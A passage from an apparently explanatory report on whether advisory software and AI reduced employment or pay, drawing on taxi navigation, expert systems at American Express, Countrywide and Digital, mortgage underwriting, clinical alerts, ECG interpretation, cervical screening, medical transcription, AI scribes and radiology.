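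This fits the model's prediction about who benefits, as does an experiment with customer-support staff that Ide and Talamàs cite. But the effect is small. Less skilled drivers saved about one minute per search, which was roughly 4 percent of their working day, since searching took up 58 percent of drivers' working time. Drivers also had the app on for only 5 percent of searches, and 61 percent never tried it.

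The study did not measure earnings either. Yokohama's drivers usually receive 45 to 60 percent of their fares, so finding passengers faster should raise their pay, but some of those passengers might otherwise have hailed another taxi. Kanazawa and colleagues acknowledge that if every driver used the app and demand stayed the same, drivers could take customers from one another. But shorter waits might persuade more people to take taxis. The trial covered about 6 percent of the city's drivers, so it cannot show which effect would be larger. It also involved no self-driving taxis, so it provides no comparison with AI that acts.

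### When advice lets newcomers in

Advice that makes a job easier can also bring in newcomers, as computers did with inventory clerks' work. Yokohama's drivers had some protection from this because Japan did not permit ride-hailing services such as Uber at the time. London's taxi drivers had less protection. To drive a black cab, they must memorise 25,000 streets for a test called the Knowledge, while Uber drivers can follow directions on a phone. Quartz's *A London taxi driver needs to memorize 25,000 streets* reported that applications to study for the test had fallen by 20 percent.

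Better evidence on pay comes from the United States, where Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied Uber's arrival city by city. They found that the number of self-employed taxi drivers rose by almost 50 percent on average, and that the pay of salaried drivers fell by about 10 percent compared with cities that Uber had not entered (Oxford Martin School, 2017). They found no loss of jobs. They argued that higher earnings among Uber's own drivers made up for the fall across the market as a whole (Fortune, 2017), but those earnings did not go to the salaried drivers whose pay fell.

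It is unclear how much of the 10 percent fall in pay came from navigation software. Uber also matched drivers with nearby passengers and gave people a new way into the trade, and either could have lowered incumbents' pay even if every driver had already known the streets. One experienced New York driver told Fortune (2016) that his income was down and complained about newcomers who "rely on technology", but a single driver's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The study of Uber's arrival is better evidence that easier entry can lower pay without reducing employment than it is of the effect of advice alone.

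Autor sees the same mechanism as an opportunity. Computers and globalisation hollowed out middle-skill work, and Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI could help restore it by letting more people make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. He presents this as a possibility, "not a forecast". In his Noema essay, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, he says these workers would still need foundational training, so his proposal is more modest than the model, in which a person who knows nothing can earn 0.85.

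Autor's new decision-makers are like the newcomers to the taxi trade, and doctors and lawyers are like the drivers who were already there. Whether doctors and lawyers lose as the salaried drivers did depends partly on how much demand grows when prices fall. Newcomers could serve people who now go without legal help because of its cost, but if there are few such people, the newcomers would have to win clients from established lawyers.

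## What happened to the jobs that expert systems advised?

In the 1980s, companies began buying software that gave professional advice. Most of these programs were expert systems, which reproduce a specialist's reasoning in one narrow field. Developers interviewed specialists or watched them work, then wrote down what they learned as if-then rules. A rule about card payments might be "if the charge is ten times the customer's usual spending and the last bill is unpaid, then treat the charge as risky". The program compared its rules with the facts of a case, and each conclusion could trigger further rules until the program reached a recommendation. It could also list the rules behind its advice, because people had written every rule.

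*Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes expert systems used to prospect for oil, find faults in car engines and decide whether to grant loans. One British product advised managers on whether they could lawfully dismiss an employee. Other systems suggested diagnoses to doctors. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) estimated that several hundred mid-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use, but called its method "less than scientific".

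Writers at the time took little interest in how expert systems affected employment. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Edward Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and H. Penny Nii, described how large corporations were using the systems. A 1988 *Los Angeles Times* review criticized the book for giving "only one vague paragraph" to workers whose jobs the machines might replace. Most evidence about jobs therefore has to come from companies' accounts of their own software.

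### Card authorization at American Express

According to Harvard's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, a shop that wanted approval for a large American Express charge in 1988 had to telephone the company, where an employee made a quick judgement. Computers already approved most charges. Employees called authorizers handled the rest, such as charges by cardholders who had not paid earlier bills or were suddenly spending heavily. The Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system built for these charges, went into service late that year.

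Kingston describes a system that only advised human authorizers on card charges. It collected the cardholder's records, supplied polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone, and recommended granting or declining the charge, citing the company policy behind each conclusion. In tests it handled 96.5 percent of transactions correctly, against an average of 85 percent for human authorizers. But it lacked common sense. Unlike an authorizer, it could not infer anything from the name of the shop or make allowances for a customer whose wife had just had a premature baby.

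Other accounts gave the software a larger role. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that "the computer will decide" whether a usually careful spender could buy a $5,000 rug. A few years later, the company's own description, *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), reported that the Authorizer's Assistant resolved some charges automatically and sent the others to an authorizer with supporting advice. By then, the software had replaced the authorizer for the charges it resolved and was an assistant only for the rest.

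The best-known figure for the system's effect on labour comes from *AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column by Harvey Newquist. It says that the system "does the work of 700 authorizers" and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. A Computerworld article that Wiseman (2003) quotes in *Authorization Assistance* repeats the 700 figure and attributes the savings claim to American Express. The two figures are compatible, since a saving of $20 million would be about $29,000 per authorizer. Wages could therefore explain much of the saving, though the company also hoped to reduce losses from fraud and bad debts.

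Neither account explains where the figure of 700 came from. The simplest method would be to divide the number of charges the system settled by the number a single authorizer could handle. That would measure the labour the company no longer needed, and the result would be the same whether American Express had dismissed 700 people or had avoided hiring 700 more as it grew.

In October 1992, American Express announced that it would eliminate 4,800 of the 53,000 jobs in its card and travel division through layoffs, early retirement and attrition. The Los Angeles Times' *4,800 Jobs Cut at American Express Unit* (1992) attributes the division's troubles to competition from other card issuers and to the recession. American Banker's *Rivals Spurred American Express Revamping* reports that when the company later planned to cut up to 6,000 more jobs, its executives told staff that the card business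 cost much more to run than its most efficient competitors and was too slow to change. Neither report connects the cuts to the Authorizer's Assistant, though some authorizers may have been among those who left, since a company trying to reduce costs has good reason to cut jobs where software has reduced the work.

Avoided hiring fits the rest of the record better. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list the purposes of such systems as supporting growth while controlling expenses, reducing the number of cases that reach an analyst, and shortening training. The system also expanded from the company's Green card to all its cards, in the United States and abroad. If growth absorbed the savings, most of the 700 were people the company never recruited, so they would not appear in any count of layoffs.

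The system also created jobs, but apparently very few. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, found it still running after 13 years, with more than 3,000 rules at its core. The president of the company that built it told Hernandez that five people maintained it, and that most organisations would assign 30 to 40 to a system of that size. Even 40 jobs would have offset less than 6 percent of the labour that the system reportedly saved.

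### A system with adjustable authority

American Express's next expert system, the Credit Assistant, advised analysts who reviewed accounts that statistical models had marked as risky. Its advice ranged from looking at the account again in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Analysts had needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case. With the system, a single transaction gathered the data, summarised it and recommended what to do.

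Yet Newquist reported that the company put the productivity gain at only 20 percent and the savings at no less than $1.4 million a year. Looking up records was probably a small part of the job. Analysts still had to reach cardholders by telephone, and an account could stay under review for weeks. If the number of accounts had stayed the same, a 20 percent gain would have let the company employ about a sixth fewer analysts.

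The Credit Assistant did not remain purely advisory either. Dzierzanowski and colleagues describe planned additions that would let it decide some cases and write letters to cardholders. If volumes were unexpectedly high, a manager could also use a control panel to give the system more authority to resolve certain cases without a person. A company is most likely to hire or pay overtime when volumes are high, so software that takes over only at those times can still prevent hiring.

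### Mortgage underwriting

A mortgage underwriter judges whether a loan is an acceptable risk, given the lender's policies, the borrower's finances and the value of the property. Golibersuch (1995) wrote that the work relied heavily on individual experience and that it was hard for one person to know enough about many types of loan and local markets. In the early 1990s, people still did most underwriting by hand.

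Countrywide, a fast-growing American mortgage lender, started developing an expert system called CLUES in 1991. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that the developers derived its rules by observing expert underwriters, and that its main goal was to increase the number of loans per employee. CLUES went into operation in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that it was soon processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches.

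CLUES, Countrywide's expert system for underwriting, could approve a loan but could not refuse one. Countrywide funded the loans it approved without further review and sent all other applications to a human underwriter. This protected borrowers from being refused by a machine, but it did much less to protect underwriters' jobs, because they no longer reviewed the loans that CLUES approved.

Countrywide's headcount could still have risen. American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages* reported that the company wanted efficiencies "to accommodate its rapid growth". By late 2003 it was processing more than 100,000 loans a month, according to MindBox (2003), which supplied the software behind CLUES. A lender growing that quickly can halve the labour in each loan and keep recruiting. Its underwriters might see no harm from the software, even though the company would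 have needed more of them without it.

Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders and resells them as securities, released its Desktop Underwriter system in June 1995. The system was formally an adviser. According to *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997), it issued one recommendation on the borrower's credit and another on whether the loan met Fannie Mae's requirements. Freddie Mac, its main competitor, had a similar system called Loan Prospector, which rated most ordinary applications "accept" or "caution". A loan marked "caution" could still qualify, but only after a person had underwritten it.

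In practice, a recommendation to accept often replaced the underwriter's assessment. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite lenders that ran every application through one of the systems and underwrote by hand only those it did not accept. The lender still made the loan, but the recommendation had made the underwriter's work on it unnecessary. Desktop Underwriter, which only recommended, therefore had much the same effect on an accepted application as CLUES, which approved loans itself.

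### How much labour did the mortgage systems save?

Fannie Mae claimed that automated underwriting had raised productivity by 14 percent since 1995. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* explains that productivity here meant the year's total volume of new mortgages divided by the number of people employed in mortgage banking. Taken at face value, the increase means that each unit of lending needed about 12 percent less labour.

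There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused all of this. The calculation includes everyone in mortgage banking, most of whom were not underwriters, and it covers a huge wave of refinancing. Volume per employee rises during such a wave if lenders work their staff harder or hire more slowly than business grows. If Fannie Mae measured volume in dollars, larger loans would also count as higher productivity, even if each loan took as long as before. Fannie Mae was also promoting its own product.

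According to the same article, the systems helped lenders get through the refinancing wave "without adding significant staff". This is probably the most direct evidence about jobs in the mortgage case. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that lenders had to expand their underwriting capacity quickly in earlier refinancing booms. The software seems to have reduced the need for extra workers, many of whom would presumably have lost their jobs when the wave ended.

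Johnson and Tzur-Ilan provide much stronger evidence about lending itself. They compared lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early, which applied new statistical rules from the start, with early users of Desktop Underwriter, which at first mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. Lenders probably chose between the two based on which company already bought their loans, so the choice should have had little to do with local conditions. Within the same postal area, lending that was large relative to the borrower's income rose about 10 percent more among Loan Prospector users. The new rules let people borrow more, and house prices rose as a result.

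Automation can therefore increase demand for credit by changing who can borrow and how much, as well as by lowering the price. But underwriting a bigger loan to the same household takes no longer than underwriting a smaller one, so this growth in credit may not have created much underwriting work. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found that automation shortened the wait from application to closing by about four days on average, far less than Fannie Mae's goal of cutting it from eight weeks to five days. They did not measure employment, and the wait includes days when nobody is working on the loan, so the labour saved could have been more or less than four days suggests.

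By 2023, lenders were using Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system to underwrite about two-thirds of new American mortgages. People also examined some of those loans, so this does not mean that two-thirds of underwriting work had disappeared.

### When each underwriter handled fewer loans

The number of loans per underwriter at larger lenders fell by four-fifths over ten years, from about 165 a month to 33, according to Mortgage Bankers Association figures reported in LoanLogics' *Underwriter Productivity Declines*. It should have kept rising if underwriting software were the main influence on labour per loan.

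LoanLogics, which sells software for checking loans, gives two connected reasons. At the start of the decade, many loans required little or no documentation, so underwriters often had little to review except the property appraisal. After many of those loans failed, lenders had to verify incomes and assets again, and new consumer-protection rules added more work. A fall in lending could also have contributed, because lenders that keep their staff through a quiet period process fewer loans per person.

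The change is much larger than any effect claimed for the software. Lenders would have needed five times as many underwriters to handle the same number of loans. The extra work came from requirements about what a lender must check, not from a sign-off rule. Such requirements preserve labour only while checking takes human time, and LoanLogics expected technology to help raise the number of loans per person again.

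Official statistics are of limited help in tracking underwriting jobs. The US occupational classification counts loan underwriters as loan officers, along with the people who find and advise borrowers, so growth in sales jobs could hide a fall in underwriting. Insurance underwriters have their own category. In recent years the Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected that their numbers will decline, partly because of automated underwriting, but this forecast is not evidence that the software has reduced employment.

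### XCON at Digital

Digital Equipment Corporation's customers ordered computers by choosing from a long list of components. Some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked and corrected each order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. There were too few editors to keep up, and many attempts to automate their work had failed.

John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON, which took over this checking. It completed and validated each order and worked out where every component should go in the cabinets. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, XCON came to configure every computer in the VAX-11 line, the company's main one, that Digital made in the United States. People still sold and assembled the machines.

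Like paralegals, the technical editors only advised other people, so a rule that only people may assemble computers would have done nothing for them.

Polit gives no count of editors before or after XCON, so what happened to them is unknown. The saving doesn't imply that Digital dismissed them, because much of it came from fewer errors, and catching a missing part before an order ships doesn't remove anyone's job. Relieving a bottleneck can also create work, because the factory can then build more machines.

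He says much more about the new work. Carnegie Mellon delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules, which Digital had to correct and extend. Digital formed a maintenance group, which needed about a year and a great deal of help from the university before it could take over. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500 because each new component needed its own. When Digital added XSEL, a related system that helped sales staff tailor orders, the XCON group had no time for it, so the company had to train other employees.

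Digital eventually set up a formal training programme, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. This reinstated more labour than the five people at American Express, but the work went to different workers. Most of the first maintenance group were engineers. An editor who knew which parts fitted together had some of the necessary knowledge, but would still have had to learn rule-based programming.

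XCON needed upkeep partly because people had to write and revise every rule by hand, whereas later systems learn many of their patterns from data. The number of maintenance jobs at Digital is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs newer AI will create.

### Success stories without a comparison

All three employers were growing or taking on new kinds of work while they introduced the software, and none published an estimate of what would have happened without it. Measuring the effect on jobs would require tracking employment at similar companies that adopted an expert system at different times, much as Johnson and Tzur-Ilan did for credit. Without that comparison, growth or decline in a workforce doesn't show how much labour the system saved.

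Companies also preferred to write about systems that worked. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, judged that many well-publicised applications had "proven to be pure hype". He found that many early systems had not lasted long, usually for reasons other than technical or economic failure. Users would not accept them, developers left, or the company's priorities changed. When a company abandons a system, people presumably take the work back, so a figure for labour saved in the first year may no longer hold by the fifth.

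### Easy cases and exceptions

At American Express and in mortgage lending, software settled the cases it could handle confidently and passed the rest to people. In card authorization, an ordinary computer system approved most charges, the Authorizer's Assistant settled some of the rest, and human authorizers received the exceptions with advice. XCON fits this pattern less well because it was meant to configure every order of a given type.

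The share of cases a machine handles can be larger than the share of labour it saves. If 800 of 1,000 loan applications are easy and take ten minutes each, and the other 200 are difficult and take 40 minutes each, then each group takes 8,000 minutes. Software that approves all the easy applications would handle 80 percent of the cases but remove only half the work.

If its advice also shortens each difficult case to 30 minutes, the total falls to 6,000 minutes. Under a rule that software may only advise, a person would have to approve the easy applications too, which at two minutes each would bring the total to 7,600 minutes. The rule would preserve some work, but less than half of the original 16,000 minutes would remain. The number of applications would have to more than double to keep everyone employed.

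The effect on pay is less certain. Underwriters who keep only the difficult loans resemble the accounting clerks in Autor and Thompson's study, whose numbers fell and whose pay rose after computers took over the simpler tasks. But the software at American Express also advised on the exceptions, and the company expected this to reduce training. The Credit Assistant wrote scripts for analysts to use with cardholders and tracked which collection practices each state allowed. If less experienced people can handle the difficult cases, an employer has less reason to pay for experience.

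## Did clinical decision support reduce the need for clinical staff?

American Express and Countrywide let their software decide easy cases on its own. In medicine, clinicians have usually made the final decision, so hospitals and laboratories come closer to a test of advice-only AI.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information to help them decide how to care for a patient. It includes computerised guidelines, ready-made sets of orders and pop-up alerts, which *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* describes as one of the dominant forms. Radiologists' imaging software and software that reads heart traces or finds suspicious cells do a similar job. Speech recognition fits the definition less well because it drafts a record instead of recommending care, but drafting counts as advice too.

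### Alerts that add work

A drug alert appears when a doctor prescribes something that could interact with another of the patient's medicines. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Without the software, the doctor would either have remembered the interaction or missed it. Neither takes any time, so the alert replaces almost no human work.

Doctors override most alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. But their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33 percent) or adjust the dose (27.1 percent) as recommended. Many of them kept the drug and accepted at least part of the advice, though a stated intention is weak evidence that they followed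 through.

Doctors accept more alerts when the advice closely fits the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. The override rate was 4 percent in emergency care and 52 percent in family and internal medicine.

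Responding to an alert usually takes very little time. The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research on one large academic health system that generated 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for its inpatients. Clinicians spent about 71 hours a month on them, which is just under five seconds per alert and less than half of one full-time job across the whole system.

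Some alerts take longer. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that staff in cancer clinics spent 53 seconds per patient encounter completing an alert about smoking and 52 seconds postponing it. The alert appeared an average of 2.7 times before anyone completed it, so postponing it could take longer than completing it. Messages that don't interrupt doctors also create work if they prompt a doctor to look something up. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors opened from a list. After about a third of them, the doctor went straight to the patient's record and spent an average of 106 seconds on that patient in the next five minutes.

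Alerts might still save labour elsewhere in the hospital, because a patient who avoids a harmful drug needs less care afterwards. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions in inpatient medication errors of up to 81 percent, but none of these studies counted staff. The alerts themselves add work, though far too little to make a hospital hire anybody.

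### Fifty years of computer-read heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In the 1960s, researchers developed computer programs to read ECGs, and hospitals began using the programs in the early 1970s, according to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*. The program suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor still confirms or changes today. This makes ECG reading one of the longest-running examples of a machine that advises rather than acts.

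The advice does save time. *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) reports a randomised trial in which 40 primary care doctors were given ten written cases with ECGs. The half who also received the computer's report spent 15 seconds, or 25 percent, less on each ECG. They diagnosed more accurately overall, but they were also more likely to agree with the report when it was wrong. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each, and the computer's interpretation cut their reading time by 28 percent.

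A larger, more recent experiment found a bigger time saving, but its design probably exaggerates the effect. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, had 892 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers read 30 ECGs unaided, then the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report. Participants took 52 seconds less per ECG the second time, but some of that saving may have come from practice or from remembering the traces.

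Doctors often change what the computer suggests. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that doctors changed about 30 percent of 159,630 automated readings. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent, while those with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5 percent.

In the United States, payment rules give doctors a reason to keep reading ECGs. Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, covers computer analysis of ECGs, but *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004), a policy from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, covers their review and interpretation "only by a physician". A 1993 law also requires Medicare to pay for the interpretation separately from the patient's visit. *CMS Final Rule on X-Ray/EKG Interpretations*, published by the American College of Emergency Physicians, contains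 the rules for emergency departments that took effect in 1996. Under these rules, Medicare pays a doctor who writes a report but pays nothing extra to one who only looks over the result.

Under this rule, a doctor must sign off and is paid a fee for doing so. The national fee in 2026 is $8.35 per reading, according to D3rx's *CPT Code 93010*, a guide for medical billers. Medicare pays the same amount whether the reading takes 60 seconds or 45, so the doctor keeps the benefit of working faster. Faster reading doesn't make the service cheaper, so it doesn't increase demand.

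Medicare has since begun to pay much more for some software. Shryock (2025) reported that the company Viz.ai had announced that Medicare would pay $128.90 for AI analysis of an ECG from January 2025, about 15 times the doctor's fee. The software provides a different service from the doctor's. It searches ECGs for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that doctors often miss, and every patient it finds will need human care.

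None of the experiments measured employment, but the likely effect is small. A doctor who reads 40 ECGs a day and saves 15 seconds on each saves ten minutes a day. Cardiologists also examine patients and carry out procedures, so even a 28 percent cut in the time spent on ECGs removes only a small part of their work.

### Cervical smears and the daily slide limit

Cytotechnologists, the laboratory workers who look through a microscope for abnormal cells, spend far more of their day on the task that software has taken over. Much of their work is screening cervical smears for early signs of cancer. When they screen by hand, they search the whole slide. With the ThinPrep Imaging System, a computer scans the slide first and picks 22 small areas for them to view. According to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, they can finish the case if all 22 look normal,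 but must review the whole slide if any look abnormal.

The time saved therefore depends on how many slides need a full search after the 22 areas are checked. Suppose checking the areas takes two minutes and a full search takes six. If one slide in five needs both, the average is 3.2 minutes, 47 percent less than searching every slide in full. If every slide needed both, each would take eight minutes and the software would add work. Most smears are normal, so guided screening usually raises output. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* reports higher throughput and lists shortages of cytotechnologists among the reasons for automating.

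US rules also limit cytotechnologists to screening 100 slides in an eight-hour day and 12.5 an hour, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*, which describes practice in 2008. The limit is meant to protect accuracy, but it also sets a minimum number of staff. A laboratory that screens 1,000 slides a day needs at least ten cytotechnologists, even if each could safely screen 150.

How many jobs this protects depends on how guided slides are counted. By 2008 laboratories generally accepted that cytotechnologists could exceed the usual limits with guided slides, because they examine a smaller area of each one. If a guided slide counted as half a slide, one person could screen 200 a day under the same limit of 100, and the laboratory with 1,000 slides would need only five people.

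The limit may not have determined staffing in any case. Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh introduced the ThinPrep system in December 2004. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) reports that the hospital had 17 cytotechnologists and imaged 104,457 smears in the first year. Over 230 working days, that is about 27 imaged smears per person per day. They also had other work, so this average is a poor measure of their speed, but it suggests that the hospital employed many more people than the limit required.

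It is hard to tell what happened to cytotechnologists' jobs overall, partly because US employment statistics group them with other laboratory technologists. Changes in screening also complicate the question because they reduce the number of smears, whatever software a laboratory uses. Laboratories can now test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and women who test negative can wait longer before their next screening.

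Suppose a laboratory employs 30 cytotechnologists when women are screened every year. With the timings above, guided screening would cut that to 16, and moving to screening every three years would then cut it to about five. If the longer interval came first, it would cut the staff from 30 to ten, and guided screening would remove only about five more jobs. The software would therefore account for 14 lost jobs or about five, depending on which change came first, so a headcount alone would not show how much of the decline it caused.

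Laboratories still say they are short of staff. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* evaluates a newer AI system that shows the cytotechnologist a gallery of relevant cells. The paper cites workforce shortages and rising screening volumes, and describes smears as integral to US screening despite HPV testing. The occupation could still be shrinking, though, if people retire faster than laboratories can replace them.

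### Medical transcriptionists

For decades, American doctors recorded spoken notes, and medical transcriptionists typed them up. Speech recognition software later produced the first draft, and transcriptionists corrected it against the recording.

Employment of medical transcriptionists fell by more than half, although official forecasters had expected the need for correction to protect the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, a careers guide based on 2006 figures, put employment at 98,000 and projected growth of 14 percent by 2016. The Bureau did not expect speech recognition to reduce the need for transcriptionists significantly, because someone would have to edit the software's "inevitable errors". This reasoning is close to the popular argument for advice-only AI. The Bureau was right about the errors, and transcriptionists now spend much of their time editing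 drafts.

The table uses the 2002, May 2011 and May 2023 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages*. The survey leaves out self-employed people.

| Medical transcriptionists employed by | 2002 | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 39,140 | 29,200 | 4,980 |
| Doctors' offices | 34,480 | 20,720 | 18,360 |
| Business support firms | 11,890 | 14,840 | 16,200 |
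| All employers | 99,160 | 76,570 | 52,420 |

By May 2025 the total was 41,550, or 58 percent below the 2002 level, according to the official figures in Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary*. The current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guide, *Medical Transcriptionists*, projects a further decline of 4 percent by 2035, because speech recognition lets each transcriptionist produce more and lets doctors document a visit as it happens, without a transcriptionist.

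Outsourcing, as well as software, contributed to the job losses. Hospitals were already sending recordings to India, Pakistan and the Philippines in the 2000s, and the growth of business support firms in the table shows that they also outsourced work domestically. Hospitals account for nearly three-quarters of the jobs lost between 2002 and 2023. Some of those jobs presumably went to contractors, but these firms added only about 4,300 jobs.

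Pay showed the same split. Between 2002 and 2023, average hourly pay rose from $13.49 to $22.78 in hospitals, roughly in line with consumer prices, but only from $12.92 to $15.01 at outside business support firms. Autor and Thompson's theory would predict better pay for editors if the software took over the easy part of their work, as it did for accounting clerks. At the outside firms, pay instead fell after inflation.

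One reason may be that many employers paid transcriptionists by the line, and a line takes less time to edit than to type. *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012) profiled a Florida department manager who considered herself one of the lucky few, partly because her bonus was the same for an edited line as for a typed one.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, so the doctor no longer has to dictate. Doctors have adopted these scribes quickly. By 2026, 70 percent of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system were using one, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026).

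The best evidence on time comes from a study by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes. According to a summary in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation than non-adopters for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and 13.4 fewer minutes on the record system as a whole. Each reduction is about 3 percent of those eight hours. The hospital group Mass General Brigham described the reduction in documentation time as modest in its own announcement, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*.

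*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week. A clinician with 40 scheduled hours would save 67 minutes a week on the record system, and half a visit would take only a fraction of that time. Adopters may have used much of the rest to finish work earlier in the evening. Harvey (2026) found that an AI scribe reduced the time clinicians spent on records outside working hours. Those clinicians said that 84 percent of the drafts needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

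Other estimates of the time saved vary. In an emergency department, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* associates the software with 72.6 seconds less documentation per patient, or 28 percent. A doctor who sees 20 patients per shift would save about 24 minutes, so it would take 20 doctors to save the equivalent of one eight-hour shift. Before-and-after comparisons can overstate the savings, however. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users, so the software may have saved only about 12 seconds per visit.

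In a randomised trial described in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla, improved doctors' well-being, and DAX also reduced their task load. These results do not suggest that hospitals could manage with noticeably fewer doctors.

Human scribes, whom some doctors employ to sit in on consultations and write the notes, are at greater risk. Good figures are scarce. HealthChannels' *Will Medical Scribes Be Replaced By AI?* predicts that scribes will work alongside the software, but HealthChannels recruits human scribes and so has an interest in saying this.

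Official statistics on medical transcriptionists may offer some evidence, because the US government's occupational database lists "scribe" among their job titles. Their employment was roughly stable for several years, at 49,530 in May 2020 and 48,680 in May 2022 (Bureau of Labor Statistics figures). It then rose to 52,420 in 2023, an increase small enough to be sampling error, and fell by 21 percent over the next two years, while AI scribes were spreading. This timing is consistent with AI scribes replacing human ones, but the statistics do not separate scribes from typists, and ordinary speech recognition was also improving.

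### Whose time the advice saves

Like paralegals and Digital's technical editors, medical transcriptionists prepared work for someone else to approve. The 2002 survey already described them as returning each report to the doctor "for review and signature, or correction", so the doctor's final say did not protect their jobs. Cytotechnologists were in a stronger position because they had to check the software's 22 areas themselves, but this took less time than checking the whole slide.

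Suppose a clinic replaces a doctor's human scribe with software that drafts the notes. The doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends two minutes correcting each draft. This adds 40 minutes to the doctor's day and eliminates the scribe's eight hours of work. A rule that AI may only draft would permit this, and an inspector who checked the doctor's workload would find that the software had increased it.

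More patients could make up for some of the lost work but would not necessarily restore scribes' jobs. Each visit needs one note, however little a note costs, and screening guidelines largely determine how many smears a laboratory receives. The number of visits can grow more where patients are waiting for appointments. If 100 doctors each saw an average of half a patient more per week, the clinic would have 50 more visits a week. Nurses and receptionists would have more work, but the software would write the notes.

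## Why are there more radiologists after a decade of radiology AI?

Radiologists interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and sign the report that goes to the patient's doctor. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him comparing them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

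Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis. Some people cite the case as proof that AI creates work for experts, and others credit the rules that keep a doctor in charge. But several other developments over the same period could each have kept radiologists employed.

### The workforce since 2016

Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main association, cites a rise of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. Most of the increase between 2010 and 2022 only kept pace with population growth, as the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5.

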